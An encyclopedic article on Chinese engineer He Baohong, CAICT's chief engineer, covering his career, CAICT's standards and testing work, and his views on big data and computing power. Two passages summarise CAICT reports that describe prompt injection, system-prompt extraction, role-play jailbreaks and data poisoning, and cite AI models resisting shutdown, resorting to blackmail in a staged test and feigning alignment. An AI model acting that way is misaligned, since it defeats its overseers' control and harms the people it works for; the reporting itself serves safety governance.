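# He Baohong (何宝宏): career, standards work and public views

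## What has He Baohong's career at CAICT been?

He Baohong (何宝宏) is a Chinese engineer who works on internet technology, cloud computing and data centres. In September 2026, He Baohong was chief engineer (总工程师) of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT, 中国信息通信研究院), a research body under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT). Before that promotion, He Baohong directed CAICT's Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute. He Baohong has also held posts in industry alliances and standards bodies and written books on technology.

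He Baohong's title of chief engineer comes from 证券时报's *中国信通院总工程师何宝宏：构建差异化算力布局体系*, a short item published by the financial daily Securities Times on 12 September 2026 about a speech at the 2026 China Computing Power Conference in Langfang. "Computing power" (算力) is the Chinese policy term for data-centre processing capacity. Four minutes later, 每日经济新闻 published the same text under the same title, *中国信通院总工程师何宝宏：构建差异化算力布局体系* (2026), and credited Securities Times, so the two count as one source. Still, a reporter covering a conference speaker is unlikely to get the speaker's title wrong. Neither newspaper gave the date of the appointment.

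### The academy and the ministry

CAICT (中国信通院) traces its work back to the 1950s. It describes itself in its 2021 service handbook, *产品服务导册*, as a research institution directly under MIIT. It is legally a "public institution" (事业单位), a state body that is neither a government department nor a company.

CAICT has changed its name more than once. Its previous English name was the China Academy of Telecommunication Research (CATR), and New America, a US think tank, noted in its *Profile* (2018) that people in the industry still sometimes used it. In Chinese, the older name was the "telecommunications research institute" of whichever ministry was in charge. A person who worked at MIIT's telecommunications research institute in 2013 and at CAICT in 2026 had therefore not changed employer.

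CAICT combines jobs that other countries often give to separate organisations, including helping to write policy. By its own count, it led the supporting work on drafts of 17 national-level and 112 ministry-level documents between 2013 and mid-2021. "Supporting" is vague, and the count doesn't show how much of the final wording came from CAICT.

CAICT also tests equipment. According to New America, it was a key technical certifier in China's 5G mobile network trials, which MIIT oversaw, and checked equipment against performance and other standards. CAICT's experts contributed to the Cybersecurity Law, and CAICT is one of the outside technical organisations authorised to take part in product reviews under that law. New America concluded that CAICT is more than a think tank and has "significant regulatory roles".

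CAICT's work on cloud computing, the field most closely tied to He Baohong's later posts, shows how its roles fit together. According to 中国信通院, the academy first supported the State Council's policy opinions on cloud computing and MIIT's three-year action plan. It also founded an alliance of companies around open-source cloud software, developed a system of cloud standards, and began evaluating products under the label "Trusted Cloud" (可信云). It tests data-centre servers and consults on cloud security, feasibility studies and the design of cloud projects. CAICT can therefore advise the ministry on the rules for a Chinese cloud company's market, draft the standard for the company's product, and then test the product against that standard.

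CAICT took much the same course with big data. It supported the State Council's action outline on the subject, then set up standards for big-data products and tests based on them.

### From the Internet Center to the Institute

The earliest dated position for He Baohong is from the summer of 2013. Alibaba Cloud's *He Baohong*, an English copy of an interview by the Chinese business news outlet Caixin, introduces him as "Dr. He Baohong, director of the Internet Center" at CATR, MIIT's telecommunications research institute. The reporter was writing about big data around the time of a Beijing forum on the subject on 14 August, and went to CATR after learning that an expert committee advising the ministry had held an internal meeting solely on big data at the end of 2012.

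The exact title may be mistranslated, because the English reads like raw machine translation. In it, He Baohong appears to compare big data in 2013 with cloud computing "35 years ago", or 1978, where the Chinese almost certainly had "three to five years". "Internet Center" is probably close to the original, but the translation doesn't show the centre's size or its rank inside CATR.

There is even less evidence about He Baohong's education, only the title "Dr.", with no university, field or year. The interview also doesn't say when he joined CATR, and it gives no information about his earlier technical work beyond what the centre's name suggests. It does show that by August 2013 he held a doctorate and a management post, and was answering press questions about big data and its dependence on cloud computing.

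He Baohong went on to direct the Cloud Computing and Big Data Research Institute (云计算与大数据研究所, or 云大所 in Chinese reports), which is named after those two subjects. His dates as director are uncertain. Caixin's reporter mentioned only the Internet Center in 2013, and Securities Times mentioned only the chief engineer's post in 2026, so he presumably directed the institute sometime between those years. It is also unclear whether he gave up the directorship when he became chief engineer.

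The Institute has continued to operate. On the same day as the report of He Baohong's speech, 证券时报 quoted Wang Yue as head of the Institute's department for computing centres and energy. The current director's name is harder to establish. MWC Shanghai's *Wei Li*, an undated speaker biography from a telecoms trade show, lists Wei Li as a deputy director but does not name the director.

### What the Institute covers

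The Institute's work covers more than its name suggests. Wei Li's responsibilities alone include cloud computing, open-source software, "digital transformation" (moving ordinary businesses onto digital systems) and the "computing internet" (roughly, linking separate data centres so that customers can use them as a common pool).

Data centres have had their own department. UNEP-CCC's *Li Jie*, another undated biography, describes Li Jie as vice director of the Institute's Data Center Research Department, working on policy, technology and standards. Wang Yue's department in 2026 had "computing centres" and "energy" in its title instead. This may be the same department renamed. If so, the new name follows a shift in Chinese policy from talking about data centres as buildings full of servers to talking about computing power as a national resource that needs electricity.

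Artificial intelligence is the part of the remit that is hardest to establish. CAICT now has a separate Artificial Intelligence Research Institute (人工智能研究所), which is named on the title page of 中国信通院's *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025). The institute existed by June 2025, the date of the report's first version, but the report does not give its founding date. AI was already a distinct line of work at CAICT by 2021. That year's handbook has an AI section alongside those for cloud computing and big data, and it offers tests of "trustworthy AI" (可信人工智能), CAICT's term for AI that meets requirements such as reliability, transparency and privacy protection. Because CAICT arranged the handbook by service and not by institute, it does not show who ran those tests in 2021, or whether the AI institute later took over staff and projects from He Baohong's Institute.

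The boundary between the two does not look very sharp in any case. The 2025 report is about "all-in-one machines", servers that come with an AI model and the software to run it already installed, usually on the customer's own premises. The AI institute's researchers surveyed the companies that make them and found that 89.4% preinstall open-source models. They also wrote a buying guide for government offices, banks, hospitals and factories. But much of the report deals with processors, storage, network bandwidth and ways of sharing hardware between users, which a cloud computing institute would normally handle too.

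### The chief engineer's post

CAICT's chief engineer holds a senior technical post for the whole academy, above the level of its institutes. The post can be confused with that of the ministry's chief engineer. Zhong Zhihong, who held the ministry's post in September 2026, spoke at the same Langfang conference as He Baohong on the same day.

No detailed job description is available for the post of chief engineer, so the best guide is the work of earlier holders. Yu Xiaohui held the post in 2014, when the academy was still called CATR. *YU Xiaohui*, a biography from the UN telecommunications agency, ITU, lists research on industry strategy, policy, planning and network technology, with a recent focus on broadband, mobile internet, the Internet of Things and smart cities. Yu also led the Chinese group of technical experts in an EU-China cooperation programme on "smart green" cities. This suggests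 that the post involves taking a broad view across many fields and often representing the academy to outsiders. He Baohong's appearance in Langfang fits that description, as does New America's remark that senior CAICT leaders often speak at industry conferences and write articles giving MIIT's view of a technology.

The post can lead to high office. Yu later headed CAICT and was a vice-minister of MIIT by 23 September 2026, according to *工业和信息化部：加快信息通信网络和行业智能化升级* (周, 2026), which quoted Yu's speech at a communications exhibition in Beijing. Hu Jianbo, a former vice-president and chief engineer of CAICT, moved laterally to another part of the government. The news site zgm.cn reported that Hu became the first head of the National Data Development Research Institute, which the National Data Administration formally opened in April 2025. These are only two careers, and they are easy to find because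 both people moved on to prominent jobs. They are weak evidence about what usually happens to a CAICT chief engineer, and weaker still about what He Baohong will do next.

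## What part has He Baohong played in industry alliances and standards?

There is no firm list of He Baohong's posts in industry alliances and standards bodies. The most likely places to look are four bodies where CAICT colleagues held posts, though there is no confirmed title or date for He Baohong at any of them. The four are the Open Data Center Committee, the Trusted Blockchain Initiatives, the Internet Society of China, and the China Communications Standards Association (CCSA), which writes industry standards through technical committees.

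He Baohong was not among the 71 people MIIT proposed in April 2020 for a national committee on blockchain standards. The Block's *China announces members of its national blockchain committee* (2020) printed all the names. The two from CAICT were Liu Duo, its president at the time, and Wei Kai, a deputy director of the Institute. He Baohong's absence doesn't mean much, since CAICT could hardly send everyone. The Institute's role in standards is far better documented than his own.

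### Two jobs at once

Senior people at CAICT often held an outside post alongside their main job. The examples below come from ITU's *Biographies* (2021), an ITU page on Liu Duo, and biographies from MWC Shanghai and UNEP-CCC.

| Person | Post at CAICT | Outside posts | Date of the biography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu Duo | President, appointed 2016 | Vice-chair of CCSA; vice-president of the Internet Society of China; chair of the Alliance of Industrial Internet | Undated, 2016 or later |
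| Wei Kai | Deputy director of the Institute | Secretary general of the Trusted Blockchain Initiatives; chair of an ITU focus group on distributed ledgers | 2021 |
| Wei Li | Deputy director of the Institute | Chair of CCSA's committee on cloud standards and open source (TC608); leader of a second CCSA cloud group; secretary general of an Internet Society of China committee | Undated |
| Li Jie | Vice director of the Institute's data-centre department | Vice-chair of the Open Data Center Committee | Undated |

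The director of the Institute was probably not the exception, but this is only an inference and doesn't establish a title or a year.

Some of these bodies were barely separate from CAICT. CAICT launched the Trusted Blockchain Initiatives in 2018, according to the two bodies' joint white paper, *区块链白皮书* (2019), and Wei Kai, who ran the alliance's secretariat, was a CAICT employee. The Open Data Center Committee had more founders. According to UNEP Copenhagen Climate Centre's *Open Data Center Committee ODCC*, CAICT sponsored it together with Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, China Telecom and China Mobile, with Intel as a consultant. Its work includes server cabinets, modular data centres and open networks, which the sponsoring companies buy or build in bulk.

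### From a topic to a test

China has national standards and, below them, sector standards with prefixes such as YD for communications. MIIT leads on the sector standards for information and communications technology, according to SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standardisation. Industry alliances also write their own standards. Only national standards can be mandatory, so a company is legally free to ignore what CCSA or an alliance publishes.

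The process begins with a proposal, often a joint one. In June 2026 CAICT led more than ten operators, equipment makers and research bodies, including China Unicom, China Mobile, Vodafone and Huawei, in proposing two standards on AI in broadband networks. TMTPost's *中国信通院牵头立项两项AI宽带网国际标准* (2026) reported that the Broadband Forum, an international industry body, accepted both as projects. At that stage the forum has agreed to a standard being written, but the standard does not yet exist.

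A working group then takes over the topic. *Standardization on AI and Big in China* (Zhang, 2019), a set of slides from the Institute for a conference in Denmark, lists nine working groups in TC601, the CCSA big-data committee that CAICT took the lead in establishing. The groups covered subjects such as databases, data circulation, government data and security. Members of a group write a draft, companies comment on it, and the group revises the text and submits it for approval.

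Zhang said one attraction of an alliance is that it can move faster. The slides show 32 big-data standards at alliance level since 2014, compared with 16 industry standards since 2015 and two at ITU. These counts are a crude measure, since one standard may run to five pages and another to fifty, but they fit the idea that a text first appears at the alliance.

Vendors then submit products to CAICT, which checks their functions or performance against the published standard. Zhang put the number of big-data products tested at 5 in 2015, 13 in 2016, 34 in 2017 and 76 in 2018. It isn't clear whether these are yearly figures or running totals. If they are running totals, CAICT tested 42 new products in 2018, still twice as many as in 2017. The largest test used 100 terabytes of data, and the largest cluster had 10,000 machines.

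CAICT hoped these tests would push suppliers to sell finished products instead of building a new big-data system for each customer. A common test makes that easier because buyers can compare products without commissioning a trial of each. The tests were modelled on CAICT's "Trusted Cloud" label, which had been running for six years by 2019. According to Zhang's slides, the label builds trust among consumers and can "show power of vendors".

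### The blockchain tests

Blockchain is the clearest example of the whole sequence. A blockchain is a shared record that many computers keep synchronized without a central owner. In 2018 Chinese companies were selling many competing blockchain platforms. The Trusted Blockchain Initiatives started on 9 April that year and had 267 members by June 2019, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei, Microsoft, Intel, SAP and Oracle.

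The alliance produced a six-part standard covering a reference framework, general requirements, and methods for assessing functions, performance, blockchain sold as a cloud service, and security. Two related drafts had gone to CCSA for approval as industry standards. At ITU, CAICT and others set up a standing group on distributed ledgers and started two more standards, one of them on assessment criteria. Wei Kai, a deputy director of the Institute, was that group's rapporteur by 2021, while also serving as secretary general of the alliance.

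CAICT then ran the tests. In the results for functions, Zhang listed twenty platforms by name, without scores. A customer could learn from such a list that a platform had been through the process, but not whether it was better than the others.

The performance test was more informative. It ran seven commercial platforms on identical hardware with a common measuring tool, TrustedBench, in networks of 4, 8 and 16 machines. With four machines, the best platform scored 50,487, presumably in transactions per second, though the slide has no unit. The average was 11,262 and the median 3,079, so one platform was far ahead of the rest. If the average covers all seven, the other six averaged about 4,700. Adding machines hardly changed the top score, which was 48,774 with sixteen.

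These figures are useful for understanding the state of the technology, but much less useful to a buyer, because the slide does not match scores to companies. A buyer would most want to know who scored 50,000 and who scored 3,000.

### The 2023 report on large models

In 2023 the Institute applied much the same approach to large AI models. With the Chinese AI company SenseTime, it wrote *大模型可信赖研究报告* (SenseTime and the Institute, 2023), a report on making such models trustworthy. Work began in September and moved through preliminary research, framework design, drafting, comments and revision, and the published version is dated December. Ant Group, Alibaba, Alibaba Cloud and Baidu were the main contributors. The editorial note credits organisations and not He Baohong, so there is no basis for treating the report as a statement of his own views.

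The authors sorted the risks by the part of the system in which they arise.

The lowest layer is the software framework that developers use to train a model. The paper's example is TensorFlow, Google's framework, in which researchers disclosed 24 security holes in September 2020, two of them critical. An attacker who gets in at this level can steal the model or its training data. The remedies are mostly ordinary security measures, such as scanning for known holes, controlling access, encrypting files and running the model in an isolated part of the processor.

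Training data may contain personal information, biased samples, or material planted to corrupt the model. The paper recommended vetting each source, cleaning the data, and using automatic checks for planted material. It also described a "sandbox" for cases where one company owns the data and another owns the model. The data owner uploads encrypted data and gets back an adapted model, and neither side has to hand over what it owns.

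Risks in the model itself include prompt injection, in which an attacker writes inputs to get round the model's rules. The attacker may hijack the output, extract the operator's hidden instructions, or use role-play to "jailbreak" the model. Models can also fail on inputs as simple as misspelled words. The paper proposed attacking the model deliberately before release, then retraining it on the failures. It favoured reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's answers and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer, but warned that a model might learn to deceive the system that scores it and only appear aligned. It therefore called for research on more automated forms of oversight.

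The last category covers problems with the model's output: false statements, text that conflicts with "mainstream social values", and content that nobody can trace. The list of harmful output includes politically sensitive material as well as hate, pornography and violence. "Trustworthy" in a Chinese standard therefore covers some political control of content along with reliability and safety. The proposed measures were filters, human reviewers and digital watermarks.

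Little in the catalogue was new in December 2023, and it covers what can go wrong better than how to measure it. CAICT had started a series of evaluation standards for large models, including what the paper calls China's first trustworthiness standard for the field, but the paper acknowledges that test standards were still scarce and that sound tools and methods were lacking.

### What CAICT added in 2026

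CAICT (2026) took up that problem in *人工智能安全治理研究报告*, a report on AI safety governance published in January. The academy as a whole produced the report, and the preface traces it to CAICT papers from 2021, 2022 and 2024, not to the SenseTime report. The test data on false output came from the separate AI institute, so at least some model testing seems to have been done outside He Baohong's old Institute by then. CAICT did not credit He Baohong in this report either.

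The 2023 report identified poisoned data as a risk. The main change in the 2026 report is that it also sets out what companies need to do, which includes forming a governance team, writing risk limits, testing systems before launch and monitoring them afterwards. It gives examples from firms that had taken these measures. CAICT called its framework "two horizontal, three vertical" (两横三纵) because it applies management and technology across the development, deployment and use of a system.

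CAICT had also built a safety benchmark with more than 30 organisations through the Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance (AIIA). The benchmark had over a million test items and more than 20 attack methods, and covered legal red lines, data security and social ethics. One section, for models that write code, had over 15,000 items in nine programming languages. The benchmark's size does not measure how hard it is to pass, and CAICT gave no overall pass rates.

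CAICT also covered a wider range of risks in 2026. The 2023 paper had discussed deceptive alignment in about a sentence. In 2026, CAICT cited an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 runs, and Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 84% of runs of a staged scenario. It suggested, among other responses, disguising a safety test as a routine task and monitoring a model's written reasoning for signs of a hidden plan.

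CAICT also drafted a set of AI safety commitments through AIIA in December 2024, and 22 companies had signed by the time of the report. In July 2025, 18 companies disclosed what they were doing to keep the commitments, with 43 examples covering areas such as team structure, attack testing and emergency response.

### Companies and their own criteria

An obvious objection is that companies help write the criteria by which CAICT then judges them. The Institute's own material supports this. In 2019 Zhang listed Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, JD.com and Xiaomi, which sold smart speakers, as contributors to a standard for grading the speakers' intelligence. Hikvision and Dahua, which make surveillance cameras, contributed to the computer vision standards. At least four of the twenty blockchain platforms in the functional tests came from Baidu, Huawei and Tencent, all members of the alliance that wrote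 the test.

The same problem is worse in the 2023 report. SenseTime co-wrote the report, appears repeatedly in the main text as an example of good practice, and is the subject of the first case study in the appendix. According to that case study, SenseTrust, SenseTime's set of safety tools, detects faked images with more than 99% accuracy on mainstream test sets and performs more than 20% better than its rivals against newer forgery methods. SenseTime gave no outside test for either figure. The remaining case studies cover the other contributors, Ant, Alibaba and Baidu.

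None of this proves that anyone manipulated a standard. But a company can benefit without cheating, by steering the criteria towards things its product already does well or leaving out a test it would fail. Smaller rivals and customers outside the working group may never find out what was left out.

CAICT argued in 2026 that a model's safety can't be assessed scientifically unless industry takes part. It complained that companies were doing too little, so different testers' scores could not be compared. The argument has considerable merit. Companies know how their models were trained and which attacks they face every day, and an outsider who wrote a test without them could easily measure the wrong thing. Their consent also matters, because if a standard is voluntary and vendors think it absurd, they won't submit their products for testing.

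But this argument supports consulting companies without settling how much control they should have over the final text or over what CAICT publishes. CAICT has published unflattering results. In its tests, all current language models gave false output more than 10% of the time, and models handling images as well as text did so more than 30% of the time. As with the blockchain scores, CAICT published those figures without company names. Naming the companies would answer much of the objection, but would probably also make some of them less willing to take part.

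The safety commitments raise a similar problem, because the 43 examples are the companies' own accounts of what they do. CAICT proposed trial environments and cooperation with third parties to check that such disclosures are true and the measures work. In January 2026 it still described those checks as future work.

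## What has He Baohong argued in books and in public?

There is no confirmed list of He Baohong's books with titles, publishers and dates, so his public statements are a better guide to his views. His Caixin interview about big data in August 2013 and his Langfang speech about computing power in September 2026 both go into some detail.

### Big data in 2013

Caixin's reporter had just attended the Beijing forum, part of the China Internet Conference. In Alibaba Cloud's copy, the reporter describes a room packed with several hundred people and compares the mood to talk about the internet in early 2000. That same day the State Council, China's cabinet, announced a target of more than 3.2 trillion yuan in spending on information products and services by 2015.

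In the fuller text of the interview, Alibaba Cloud's *Large data needs to end data islands*, He Baohong said that big data had no clear definition, was not yet an industry and was in a "bubble stage". He said cloud computing had already been through its bubble and was growing quickly, while people in big data were still asking what the products were and who would buy them. He compared cloud computing to an operating system and big data to a database program, since almost all big-data processing ran on a cloud platform. He thought big data would need at least three to five years to become independent of the cloud (the machine translation has "35 years"), but he was sure it would succeed because society needed it.

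The forecast held up reasonably well, although the words "at least" made it hard to prove wrong. By the end of 2018, a little over five years later, CAICT had tested dozens of big-data products, so some kind of market existed.

He Baohong also explained why everyone had started talking about big data at once. Before 2000, he said, researchers concentrated on traditional databases, which hold data in neat tables. Google, Amazon and other internet companies then began working with messier data and used the results to recommend products and place advertisements. By 2011 or 2012 they had found cheap ways to do this and were making money from it, and other industries wanted to copy them.

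He thought they could copy only part of it. His main example was Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site, which he said listed more than a billion kinds of goods and had about 3 billion page views a day. Taobao could use its records to predict what a customer would buy, judge a seller's reputation, and improve payment, insurance and delivery. A steelmaker could borrow the general tools but would have to work out for itself which of its data were worth analysing. Many companies had accepted that "data is an asset" without knowing how to count it.

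He Baohong expected internet companies such as Baidu and Alibaba to do well because they had both the technology and a constant supply of users' data. He also expected small specialist firms to do well because, although they had no data of their own, they could analyse data for industries such as steel and energy that lacked the skills.

### Data islands

He Baohong thought the main obstacle was getting hold of data. The transport authorities had traffic data, banks had financial data and telecoms operators had data on their customers, but they didn't share it with each other. He called the result "private big data" and each closed collection a "data island". Even departments within the same large state-owned company often didn't share data, so he thought it would be very hard to get those companies to share it with outsiders.

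His remedy was for the government, which he described as the main source of data, to open its data first. If it did not, he argued, the market would stay narrow and many new applications would never appear. He considered opening government data the biggest policy support big data could get, but expected it to take a long time.

He Baohong pointed to the United States, where President Obama had called for all non-secret government information, including weather data and hospital charges, to be available in machine-readable form. If a ministry releases the underlying hospital bills in that form, rather than only an average, other people can check the average, compare hospitals or build a service that the ministry never thought of. He Baohong similarly distinguished between disclosing a result and opening up the data that produced it.

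He argued for joining datasets by comparing them to networked computers. Twenty years earlier, he said, a computer was useful by itself, but nobody could have predicted what people would do once computers were connected. He expected the same from data, and asked the reporter to imagine combining data on road traffic, bank spending, phone locations and online shopping.

The analogy supports the idea that linked data would have surprising uses, but it doesn't show that those uses would be worth the cost, or that the organisations paying to collect the data would benefit. A bank, for example, has good commercial reasons to keep its data separate. He Baohong acknowledged that data also lacked common standards and quality control, and said the industry was still looking for solutions.

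### Privacy

Combining bank records with phone locations can also reveal what a particular person has been doing. When the reporter asked about security, He Baohong said that technology had made anonymity on the internet mathematically impossible. Twenty years earlier, he said, sex, postcode and date of birth had been enough to identify 87% of people, and now four places a person had visited were enough to identify 95%.

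He concluded that the law should stop widening the definition of "personal information" and should restrict what companies do with data. He said regulators should shift their attention from data collection to data use.

The figures support the worry about anonymity but not the word "impossible", because they cover only records of individuals. A table of monthly totals is much harder to trace to one person than a list of that person's trips. The risk also varies greatly between his own examples. Combining bank, location and shopping data, which he found most exciting, exposes people the most, while a government can open weather data with little danger because it identifies nobody.

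Regulating use has an advantage because companies often can't know, when they collect data, which of it will turn out to be valuable. Strict limits on collection would rule out good uses along with bad ones. But a rule about use works only if someone can detect misuse, and it doesn't restrain a thief who steals the database. A limit on collection still protects people in that case, because the data isn't there to steal. He Baohong did not explain who would check how companies used their data. He also admitted that nobody yet knew how to keep data secure on this scale, since most of it had not been linked.

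These look like his own opinions. He introduced his definition of big data with "in my opinion", and he argued against ever-wider protection of personal information soon after MIIT issued rules to protect telecoms and internet users' data. Still, the reporter had gone to him as an official expert.

### After the interview

In 2013 He Baohong said that China had no specific policy on big data, only mentions of large-scale data processing in broader plans. The State Council issued a national outline for big data two years later. DigiChina's English translation, *Outline of Operations to Stimulate the Development of Big Data* (2015), is dated 31 August.

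In an online interview that September on the government's website, 中国政府网 (2015), Shan Zhiguang of the State Information Center said that academics, companies and officials had no shared definition of big data. Shan mentioned a common threshold of a petabyte, or a million gigabytes, but said a few hundred terabytes sometimes counted too. In 2013, He Baohong had avoided a fixed threshold by defining "big" relative to the tools available. By that definition, data can stop being big when someone builds a better tool.

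He Baohong was right that opening up data would be slow, as "information islands" remained even after a policy was in place. In a May 2020 report, Xinhua's economic information service called for breaking them down and said the government urgently needed to connect its data and share it with society. It also noted some progress, including a data exchange in the city of Guiyang where organisations could trade data.

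### The 2026 speech on computing power

He Baohong spoke about data centres as chief engineer in Langfang on 12 September 2026. According to a one-paragraph news summary by 证券时报, his main request was that China move from building more computing power to getting better results from it. He also made proposals for regions, equipment, energy and regulation.

He Baohong wanted different regions to do different work:

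| Type of region | What He Baohong proposed |
|---|---|
| Leading | Improve existing centres, fill gaps where demand can't wait, and concentrate on high-value uses |
| Growing | Build up regional hubs, and let local industries' needs drive upgrades to storage, computing and networks |
| Resource-rich | Take on AI training, rarely used data and other work that needs no instant response, while building outbound networks and local industry |

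The summary doesn't name any provinces. "Resource-rich" presumably refers mainly to places with plenty of land and electricity.

The division is mostly based on delay. Someone talking to a chatbot notices if each answer takes an extra second, so it helps to have the computers nearby. Training a model can take weeks, so a short delay matters little and the machines can be a thousand kilometres away. Old records that people seldom open can also be kept far away.

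Distance still causes trouble because the data has to get there. At full speed, sending one petabyte takes more than nine days over a line that carries 10 gigabits a second, and about 22 hours over a line ten times faster. Cheap electricity in a remote province is therefore much less useful without good network links, and He Baohong asked for both together.

The benefit to the resource-rich regions is less clear. They would supply power and land for the more routine work, while the leading regions kept the profitable uses. He Baohong's call for local industry partly addresses this, but the summary gives no detail on which industries would move there or why.

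Beijing, Tianjin and Hebei were already trying something similar. At the same conference on 11 September, their governments signed an agreement to build a computing corridor around Beijing, and the organisers published a list matching suppliers of AI computing with customers. Publishing such a list costs little and can show whether real demand exists, if the companies on it go on to sign contracts.

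### Storage, networks and chips

He Baohong also proposed that every new AI computing centre install storage and networks at the same time as its processors. AI chips are expensive and can work only as fast as data reaches them. If they spend 40% of a job waiting for files or for results from other machines, they do only 60% of the work they could have done. Adding more chips to such a centre may only make them wait longer.

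The proposal covered the whole supply chain, including chips, servers, databases and models. He Baohong wanted places to size their computing, storage and network capacity to real business needs. He had given companies similar advice in 2013, telling them to start from their own industry's requirements and not copy the internet companies.

Wang Yue, from CAICT's cloud computing institute, said at the conference that fast-growing AI centres still had trouble getting different kinds of hardware to work together, running their services and making money. A centre with plenty of chips can still struggle to find customers if the customers' software doesn't run on those chips.

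### Electricity and prices

To save energy, He Baohong recommended liquid cooling and refitting older data centres. Liquid carries heat away much better than air, so operators can pack servers closer together and spend less on fans. The suggestion was fairly conventional by 2026. The evening before the speech, the server maker Inspur announced plans to raise up to 9 billion yuan, partly to develop liquid-cooled equipment for AI clusters.

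He also called for data centres to coordinate more closely with the power grid so that they could use more clean energy. Wind and solar farms sometimes produce more electricity than the grid can take. A centre that is training a model can do more work in those hours and less when power is short, while a centre answering customers' questions can shift its work much less. This proposal fits well with sending training to the resource-rich regions.

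Finally, He Baohong asked for better rules on pricing, trading, compliance and "value accounting" (价值核算), which seems to mean measuring what computing power is worth. An hour on one chip may be worth several hours on another, so a customer can't compare two centres by their hourly prices alone. A national market would need a common unit. The summary doesn't specify the unit or who should set it.

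### Does China have too much capacity or too little?

The case for using computing capacity better depends heavily on how much of it is idle. On 23 September Xinhua reported that China's AI computing capacity was 2,185 EFLOPS, where one EFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second. That is how much the machines can do, and neither Xinhua nor Securities Times gave a figure for how much of it customers were using.

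If operators raised average use by ten percentage points, they would gain the equivalent of about 218 EFLOPS without building anything. That is an upper estimate, because idle chips may be old, in the wrong place or unsuited to the customer's software.

Other evidence points towards a shortage. In April 2026, according to a headline at 每日经济新闻, the chief scientist of the state-owned China Electronics said that computing prices would keep rising in the short term. Prices don't usually rise when sellers have plenty to spare. But a shortage of good capacity can exist alongside a surplus of bad capacity, and Wang Yue's complaint about mismatched hardware suggests that this was at least partly the case. If so, He Baohong's proposals make sense, but testing them would require utilisation rates by region and type of chip, not just an average.

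China was going to keep building. 第一财经, a business news outlet, reported that the national computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment between 2026 and 2030. Yu Xiaohui, the vice-minister at MIIT, called for facilities to expand and improve together. He Baohong also assumes in his advice on new AI centres that more will be built, so his "shift" is best read as a change of emphasis.

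He Baohong gave this speech in his official role, so his own opinion cannot be separated from official policy. At the conference, Zhong Zhihong, the ministry's chief engineer, also called for more efficient use of computing power, and the State Council had discussed the national computing network the day before. He Baohong may well have believed what he said, and may have helped to shape the policy.

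### Artificial intelligence

In the Langfang speech, He Baohong described AI as a customer for data centres and as one part of a supply chain. No dated statement by him was found on AI safety, trustworthy AI, the future of large models, blockchain or open-source software, though he may have views on them.

Other people at CAICT speak publicly about AI. Four days after He Baohong's speech, Li Sun, a deputy department head at CAICT's separate AI institute, told a finance forum in Guangzhou that large models had not arrived like an atomic bomb. 凤凰网 reported that Li described gradual progress from the Dartmouth conference of 1956 through hand-written expert rules and machine learning to today's models. A 2025 release by the Chinese company DeepSeek astonished the public, but Li said specialists had noticed the company's unusually fast progress a year earlier.

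He Baohong made a similar argument about big data in 2013, when he said that an apparently sudden idea had ten years of work behind it. But what a technology can do can still jump suddenly after a long history, and Li's own example was a company improving far faster than the industry average. Li's view of AI is also not necessarily He Baohong's, since the two worked in different parts of CAICT and Li was describing the AI institute's own research.
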